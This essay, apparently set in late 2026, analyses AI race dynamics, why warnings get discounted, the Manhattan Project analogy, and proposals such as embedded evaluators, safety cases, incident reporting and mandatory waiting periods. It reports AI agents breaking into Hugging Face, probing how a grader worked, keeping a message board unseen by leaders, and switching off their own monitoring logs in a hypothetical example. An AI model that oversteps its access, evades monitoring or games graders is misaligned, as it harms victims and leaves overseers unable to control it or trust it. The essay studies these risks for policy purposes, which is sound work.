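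Anthropic's first answer also shows how a pause can fail as a signal, because a rival can take it as proof that the company that paused was careless and conclude that its own systems are fine. A pause works better as a warning if the developer explains what it found in enough detail for others to look for the same thing. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was expensive, but it was a weak signal of danger. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Rivals learned that Anthropic wanted higher standards, but they didn't learn of a particular fault to look for.

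Anthropic's position that pausing alone would be futile is also in tension with Amodei's case for the company's existence, which is that its good practices spread to its rivals in a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If Anthropic's example has that much influence, it is odd to assume that pausing, the most striking example it could set, would have almost no effect.

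The best reply is that rivals copy practices that help them hire people or win customers. Publishing a risk report does both without much sacrifice. When one developer pauses, its rivals gain customers, and they may prefer to keep that advantage rather than pause too. This probably explains why a silent pause would accomplish little. The reply is less convincing when the reasons for a pause alarm the rival's own staff, many of whom signed the July letter.

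### Is a company that matches its rivals still the careful one?

Anthropic worries, with some reason, that a developer that pauses can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Researchers can't study the faults of models they don't have, and governments listen more to leading companies. A pause of several years might also put a company out of business, because it has to keep paying for staff and chips while its products go out of date.

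The argument is weaker against a pause of a few months. Amodei wrote in September that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A company with such models could pause for a long time before its safety researchers ran out of work. He also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic could therefore fall to second place and keep much of its influence, and that by racing for the lead it induces others to race as well.

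Influence is also useful only if the company eventually uses it to do something a less careful company would not. Matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts, which is how Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* sums up Anthropic's current policy, may not be enough, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough. Halden might devote 10% of its computing power to safety while its rival devotes 9%. If the rival cuts its share to 5% and Halden, under pressure, cuts to 6%, Halden is still the more careful company and can truthfully advertise that, but its agents are more dangerous than before.

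This doesn't make the strategy insincere. Anthropic has delayed a model and given outside evaluators access to its work without being forced to by its rivals. But "we must stay at the frontier to make AI safer" can justify every future release as well as the next one. A company that sincerely believes this should be able to name in advance a sacrifice it would make that a reckless rival would not. Otherwise outsiders, and perhaps its own executives, will find it hard to tell when staying in the race has stopped being a means to safety.

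### When both sides accept the argument

Bessent gave China's refusal to pause as America's reason for not pausing. A Chinese official who read his remark could reasonably conclude that the Americans won't pause, so China can't either. Each government's refusal would then confirm the other's expectation. Often, a rival would continue only because it expects the other side to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms, such expectations are enough to keep a race going in the range of risk where the model has two equilibria.

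If pausing alone is futile because the other side would carry on, the argument supports a coordinated pause, in which developers or countries agree to slow down together. Many people who accept the argument draw this conclusion. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, saying that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

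Countries can also begin with less than a full pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get built, and proposes ways to do this within the United States alone. American companies could then no longer use one another as an excuse for not slowing down, though they could still use China.

Mowshowitz suggests asking anyone who makes this argument whether they would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. A person whose only objection is that rivals would continue should say yes. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would say no, because Amodei also thinks that AI has very large benefits and can be built safely. Those are serious reasons, but they have nothing to do with rivals, and people should weigh them separately. Warnings of misalignment bear most directly on the belief that AI can be built safely.

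The argument does not justify indifference to the warnings. People who think pausing alone is futile need good evidence of danger more than anyone, because they are relying on it to change the rival's mind. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the evidence was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, and that people who wanted a pause should make producing such evidence their "number one task". Most of the best evidence comes from inside the companies that build the models. If each company dismisses its own warnings because pausing alone would be pointless, neither government will see the case for a joint pause.

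### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of people creating a terrible weapon because they feared that a worse government would get it first. The fear was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and America knew how capable their former colleagues were. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the project, wrote in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* that he had thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a bomb.

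It was also soon out of date. Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg that June and came away not expecting a weapon in time. Germany kept a small reactor programme, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, just after Germany had decided against a comparable effort.

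The Americans didn't know this, and had good reason not to assume it. But the premise that their rival would continue was false for almost the whole project, and Allied investigators got convincing proof of that only in November 1944, when they captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

The project did not stop then. The government had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war with Japan. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. An effort that starts because of one rival can easily outlast that rival. If an AI company continues past a warning because of what a competitor is doing, it should write down what it believes about that competitor and set a date to check those beliefs.

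The Manhattan Project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed on its work, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design. A leader that races to stay ahead may do some of its rivals' research for them.

Even when they most feared a German bomb, some leaders of the American atomic bomb project thought one risk would have justified stopping. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the work, wrote in his 1956 memoir *Atomic Quest* that he and Robert Oppenheimer had agreed that the bomb must never be built unless calculations firmly ruled this out. He wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. Calculations soon showed that the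 danger was negligible. Compton was writing many years later and may have improved the story, but in his account the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to continue.

The comparison with AI is limited because America was at war with Germany, and its leaders could expect to control a bomb once they had built it. Rotblat's argument from deterrence doesn't apply to misalignment, because a second AI that nobody controls would not deter anyone from using the first.

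Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and had left by the end of December. He was the only scientist to quit the project for this reason. When he asked others why they had stayed, some said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have ended with the German threat, but feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

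His departure made no difference to the project, but this does not prove that stopping alone is futile, because hardly anyone at Los Alamos knew why he had left. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was going home because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

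## Dismissing a warning because of who gives it

When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, security officers suspected him of spying. Whether he was a spy had no bearing on whether Germany was building a bomb. Rivalry makes it easy to dismiss a warning because of who gives it, since people who see the warning as a competitive tactic can ask whom it helps instead of whether it is true. Nearly every warning helps somebody, so they can nearly always find a reason to dismiss it.

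The warnings of September 2026 drew this response from several sides at once. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. In a post reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, soon agreed with him.

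### Washington and Beijing respond

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a later post in which he claimed that the outcry was happening only because the United States was so far ahead.

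Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, objected to the consequences of slowing down rather than to anyone's motives. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he told CNN, "China will overlap us." This is the futility argument, which a person can make while believing the warning. But Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). If the leading American companies all slowed down voluntarily, the United States would lose as much ground to China as it would under a law.

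On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. He was rejecting the idea that China was the threat, though without that context his remark sounds like a dismissal of the danger of AI. The next day, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), Guo called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", so he accepted, at least in words, that AI could be a threat.

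Analysts in the state-backed Global Times went further. One told Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they carried on. Two days later the newspaper alleged an "ulterior motive" of maintaining market dominance. It pointed out that Anthropic had recently agreed to buy more than $180 billion of computing power, which a company that expected to slow down would not do.

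Trump thought the proposal would help China, and the Chinese analysts thought it would hold China back. Hsiao (2026) observes in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that the proposal had run into the rivalry it was partly meant to manage. Each side could be right about a different part of it, because Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports. But both accusations would have been just as easy to make whether what he wrote about misalignment was true or false.

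Some American critics focused on what the companies would gain at home. David Sacks, the White House adviser, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, in which he wrote that attaching conditions would show the proposal to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Others had already suspected self-promotion in June, when Anthropic first proposed a coordinated slowdown soon after filing to sell shares. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

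### What a biased source is worth

These suspicions are reasonable. Suppose a new law required every AI developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law for that reason alone. A researcher at Fudan University made this argument to the Global Times, and *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on the American conservative site Townhall, makes it too.

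A warning can also be good advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. That decision may have been responsible, but it also gave customers and investors reason to think Anthropic had a remarkable product.

A slowdown could have given Anthropic an excuse for disappointing results. According to *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 凤凰网, the company's annualised revenue grew by $17 billion between April and May, $13 billion the next month and only $5 billion the month after. The bleakest possibility it raised was that the danger and Anthropic's self-interest were both real.

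Bayes' rule shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose a disinterested expert would issue a warning in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. Her warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises a 5% probability of danger to about 30%. A company that profits from alarm might warn in 90% of dangerous cases and 60% of harmless ones. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the probability from 5% to about 7%. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the probability stays at 5%.

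It doesn't fall below 5%, though. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the company would be more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Even if Anthropic profits from giving a warning, that alone doesn't show the warning is a hoax.

Accusations about motive can also outlast the evidence that once made them persuasive. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks saying in May 2025 that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but that there was "simply no evidence" for the level of hype. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Both remarks came before the break-ins of 2026, which bear directly on his claim about the evidence but not on his claim about the motive. His early complaints also weaken the theory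 that Amodei gave warnings to sell shares, because they show that Amodei was already giving them about 18 months before the sale.

Musk changed his mind within a few days, though the evidence had changed little. According to 凤凰网, he first called an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction a "psy op", then wrote that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was right.

### What a motive leaves untouched

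Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. People can believe it happened without trusting him, because Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, both reported it.

Sacks also objected that METR, which helped to investigate the attack, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A reader who rejects METR's report entirely for this reason still has OpenAI's own account of what its agents did, but loses much of the independent evidence about why they did it. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a grader worked. That would be a strange conclusion for an alarmist to invent, because it makes the agents look less sinister than a plan to seize power would have done.

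Some selfish motives for giving a warning make sense only if the danger is real. Sacks wrote that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That gives them a selfish reason to slow down, but only if their products could do such damage. If Sacks is right about the motive, the companies believe at least part of their warning.

The content of a warning also matters. A company can boast that its model is dangerously capable, but it is much harder to boast that the model does things it was told not to do, and Sacks himself observed that the market punishes unpredictable models. In his September essay, Amodei admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, partly because the company had failed to filter out faulty training environments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador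 que renunció* (2026) also quotes him as writing that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Anthropic had already disclosed several break-ins by then, so admitting them again was less of a sacrifice than it looks, and the original disclosures are better evidence than the essay.

The accusations also conflict. Sacks thought regulation would protect the leading companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a criticism of their business sense. But if he was right about the effect of the rules, the leaders' warnings went against their own interests, and people should take them more seriously.

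### How costly were the warnings?

A sacrifice makes a warning more credible only if the person giving the warning expected the sacrifice and could have avoided it by keeping quiet. Most of the sacrifices made in September 2026 were smaller than they first appeared.

AI stocks fell around the world on 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported an early drop of 6% in an index of chipmakers. By the close, Nvidia was down 3.3% and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq index only 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, says this was because investors favoured companies that could profit by spending less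 on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public, so other companies' shareholders took most of the visible losses. Musk was a partial exception, because his company SpaceX fell 2.5% in early trading. The falls show that investors thought a slowdown was possible, not that they thought AI was dangerous.

Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment". But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out that OpenAI had already indicated it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027. Altman may therefore not have given anything up.

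Anthropic took more of a risk. The Hindustan Times article said Anthropic's bankers might lower the price or postpone the sale. The company sold its shares in November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they ended their first day 17% higher. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion in total, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

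This good outcome doesn't prove that the warning carried no financial risk, because the risk depends on what Amodei could have expected in September. If he had expected the warning to lower the share price by 5%, he would have been putting about $7.5 billion of the founders' paper wealth at risk. If he had expected it to make Anthropic look powerful and responsible, he would have been adding to that wealth. Nobody outside the company knows which he expected. Candour also had a legal advantage because, as the securities law expert John Coffee explained, disclosing risks before a sale limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes later.

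That legal pressure can itself make a statement more credible. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, disclosed that the company had delayed training a new model by more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, complains that no outsider could verify the delay, but accepts that something was delayed, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. A penalty for lying is a better way to make a statement credible than a sacrifice, since an honest company has no reason to fear it. When Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure on 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to his announcement, but investors evidently didn't see the six-week delay as a great loss.

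**Resignations.** Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, about ten weeks before it went public. That is better evidence of sincerity than anything the chief executives did in September. Townhall's columnist replied that he had worked there for four months at most. He may therefore have had few shares to lose, and he had little time to learn what happened inside the company. He had, however, previously worked at OpenAI.

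The columnist also reported that Coxon had received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. The first three accounts to spread Coxon's message belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund linked to another Anthropic investor. These ties are a good reason not to treat warnings from Coxon and the people who promoted him as independent, but they don't show that he resigned for someone else's benefit.

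Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon. But he contradicted any impression that his employer had the problem under control, just before it asked the public for money. Both men were probably sincere, though they could still be wrong. They worked at the same company and read the same arguments, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

### The China race as a lobbying argument

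People who worry about AI make the opposite accusation, that companies talk about China to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents this history:

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal | To avoid restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
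| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt | More military spending on AI and tighter export controls |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | To defeat SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising the Trump administration | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules, among other things |
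| 2025 | Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | To elect candidates who favour the industry |

OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Altman had made a similar argument in 2017, when he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

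People have used the same race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. When speakers cite the race to support a policy they already wanted, listeners should ask them to explain how the race leads to that policy.

Appeals to competition do not always discount warnings of misalignment. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth accepts that misalignment is a risk but openly judges moving too slowly to be the greater one, so anyone who disagrees can ask how he weighed the two.

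Transformer's article needs the same scrutiny as the companies it criticises. The outlet discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that Moskovitz also backs. A reader who distrusts the outlet can set aside its judgement that the race is overstated and still check the quotations from Zuckerberg's testimony and OpenAI's submission, because both documents are public.

The rivalry is real, even though lobbyists exploit it. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI in September 2026 as a new arena of rivalry between great powers and, in the same text, called for a "safety barrier" around it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line and that leaders' discoveries soon leak to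 their rivals, but they still think an American lead is worth having. A company that cites China to escape a safety test may be acting in bad faith and still be right that the test would slow it down. Someone has to estimate how much the test would slow the company down and whether it would be worth the delay.

Each country's talk of winning also makes caution harder to defend in the other. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails.

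### What survives if the source is self-interested?

Readers seldom know why someone has given a warning, but they can assume the worst and see how much is left. The method is to cross out everything that depends only on the speaker's word, and keep whatever other people have confirmed, whatever the speaker would rather have hidden, and any argument that readers can check for themselves. Applied to the warnings of September 2026, it gives these results:

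| Claim | What survives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Nearly all of it, because the victim reported the attack and OpenAI confirmed it |
| Anthropic had similar but less serious incidents | Most of it, because the company was admitting faults in its own product |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Most of it, because the company could refute its own employee by publishing one |
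| Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | The fact that agents are improving quickly, but not Amodei's dates |
| AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Evidence of what a senior researcher believes, but little support for the number |
| A Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger | Only the supporting arguments, because Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict |

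The least dramatic claims survive scrutiny best. They show that developers have lost control of their agents more than once, though not that AI will kill anyone. An executive needs this kind of evidence to decide how much weight to give the next warning.

Reassurances should have to pass the same test. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the risks of AI overblown, and his company lost 3.3% of its value in a day because of talk of a slowdown. If that financial interest means his opinion counts for little, Trump's word "hoax" also counts for little, because he offers no evidence or argument to check. Giansiracusa's objection is stronger because people can assess it without knowing anything about him. He argued that AI writing more of Anthropic's code shows that it is useful, not that it is about to transform its own development. Anyone can compare that argument with how fast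 the models improve.

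## Arrangements for acting on warnings despite competition

If a company never searches its records, explains away what it finds, or fails to pass warnings to the person who decides, it needs to get better evidence to that person, which it can do even if its rivals change nothing. A company that accepts a warning and releases the model anyway already has the evidence. It will act differently only if it would lose less by stopping or if someone else makes the decision. The proposals of 2026 address both problems, often in the same document.

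### Outside evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

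An evaluator at Halden could search the two million records while the managers prepared for the launch, and she would have no bonus that depended on the harmless explanation. If she could publish her findings, no manager could reduce them to "minor logging issues". She could therefore correct a failure to look, a biased reading and a failure to pass the warning on. She could not correct overriding, because an executive could accept the 17% figure and still release the agent, and publication would only make that decision more embarrassing.

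OpenAI's first embedded assessments are narrower than what Altman pledged. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

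In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil the pledge. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

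*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

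Evaluators' access to staff messages is important because, before the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI leaders who needed to know about the agents' message board never heard about it. Evaluators who see training data but not staff conversations could easily miss that kind of communication failure. They might still have found the board themselves, which would have been more useful than reading what the staff thought of it.

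### Making developers show that it is safe to continue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Developers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already have to make one.

Suppose Halden may release the agent only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 2%, Halden's stopping threshold when it had no rival. To lower the probability from 17% to 2%, the product team needs evidence about ten times as likely to come from a harmless agent as from a dangerous one. The earlier test flags 80% of dangerous agents and 20% of harmless ones, so one clean result isn't enough, but two independent ones lower the probability to 1.3%. A harmless agent would pass both tests 64% of the time, compared with 4% for a dangerous one. Halden could therefore meet the standard, but it would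 have to delay about a third of its harmless agents while it gathered more evidence.

This corrects the discounting of warnings, because a lack of proof that the agent is dangerous no longer counts in favour of releasing it. It also gives the product team a reason to search records it would otherwise prefer to leave alone.

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November its rules were more concrete. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI also requires a review before a model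 moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a company may approve its own safety case. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. If the leaders of a company in a close race can both set the standard and decide whether they have met it, they can lower it a little each time, as NASA did with its O-rings. A fixed threshold such as 2% would make these changes easier to spot, although the people writing the safety case could still choose favourable tests.

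### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents mainly corrects the failure to pass warnings on, but it can also correct the mistake of judging each warning separately. If three teams or companies each report one incident to the same agency, someone will at least see all three.

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that these laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. He also asked for a federal rule requiring prompt reports on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

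A company can avoid the duty to report an incident by deciding that none has happened. If Halden files the disabled logs as a software defect, the agency never hears about them. The rule therefore has to define an incident by what the AI did, such as switching off its own monitoring, not by why the company thinks the AI did it.

Reporting incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. The company that looks hardest will find the most incidents and may appear the most dangerous. In November California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit may be justified, but a lawyer at another company could conclude that a shorter list is safer. A law can reduce this incentive by punishing a company much more severely for hiding an incident than for having one.

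### People with no stake in the release

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the companies' promise of four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

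If Halden had such a committee, the engineer's memo could reach it without going through her manager, so the Accord addresses cases where a manager fails to pass on a warning. Directors who don't run the product would also have less reason to prefer the harmless explanation, though they would still answer to shareholders who may want the release.

The signatories didn't say that the committee could veto a release. "Remediated" could mean that Halden pauses until it understands the fault, or that it repairs the log and launches on time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The Accord also creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

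### Sharing the cost of waiting

None of these arrangements helps an executive who accepts the 17% figure but believes her rival will cause the same harm. In the earlier example, with r at 0.9 and G at 3, her stopping threshold was 50%. If a common rule makes the rival stop for the same checks, the rival can no longer take the lead while Halden waits, so G falls to zero. If the checks also cut r to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 2%, and pausing becomes much the better choice even without new evidence about the agent.

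In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

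Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. That made the letter easy to sign but left open what would trigger a slowdown. Without an agreed trigger, companies can support the tools for a slowdown indefinitely and never agree that it's time to use them.

Amodei was more specific in his second essay, in November, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader limits on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the waiting period, and that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models this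 way, except for safety work.

A compulsory wait mostly corrects companies' failure to look for problems. Investigating a new model normally gives rivals time to get ahead, but if every company has to wait anyway, each can search the records without losing ground. The wait stops companies from overriding warnings only if the agency extends it when somebody finds a problem. Otherwise, a company can find a problem on day 20 of a 60-day wait and carry on as planned on day 61.

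The length of the wait matters too. Anthropic took from late July until September to overturn its first explanation of the break-ins by its Claude models. An investigation like that would take longer than 14 days, though it might be finished within 60. But if training took no time, a 60-day wait would still allow six generations of AI a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Earlier models could also continue doing research while the newest one waited.

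OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. Under it, developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor their models. OpenAI argued that common standards would let careful companies continue without a competitive disadvantage, but it didn't settle who would enforce them.

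It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company that wanted to avoid reaching a threshold could therefore improve its models in ways the score doesn't capture. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

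### Power to block a model

A regulator with the power to stop Halden would correct overriding directly, because it would count losses to customers and strangers, which Halden's executive may ignore, and would have no product to launch. In June Amodei proposed an American system modelled on aircraft regulation, in which outside testing of the most powerful models would be compulsory and the government could block or reverse a release. His November plan also includes risk assessments before training and before a company's own staff use a model, so a regulator could learn of a danger well before release.

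WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one of several bills in Congress, the Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would have the government license independent assessors, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

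Under that standard, the government would bear the burden of proof, as the Thiokol engineers did when they had to prove that the boosters would fail. A power limited to obvious emergencies will seldom apply to an ambiguous warning. Halden's agent, for example, has a 17% chance of being dangerous, but nobody could show that a catastrophe is imminent.

According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI complained that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft in October, which would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his priorities. His support for a specific bill would be better evidence than either essay.

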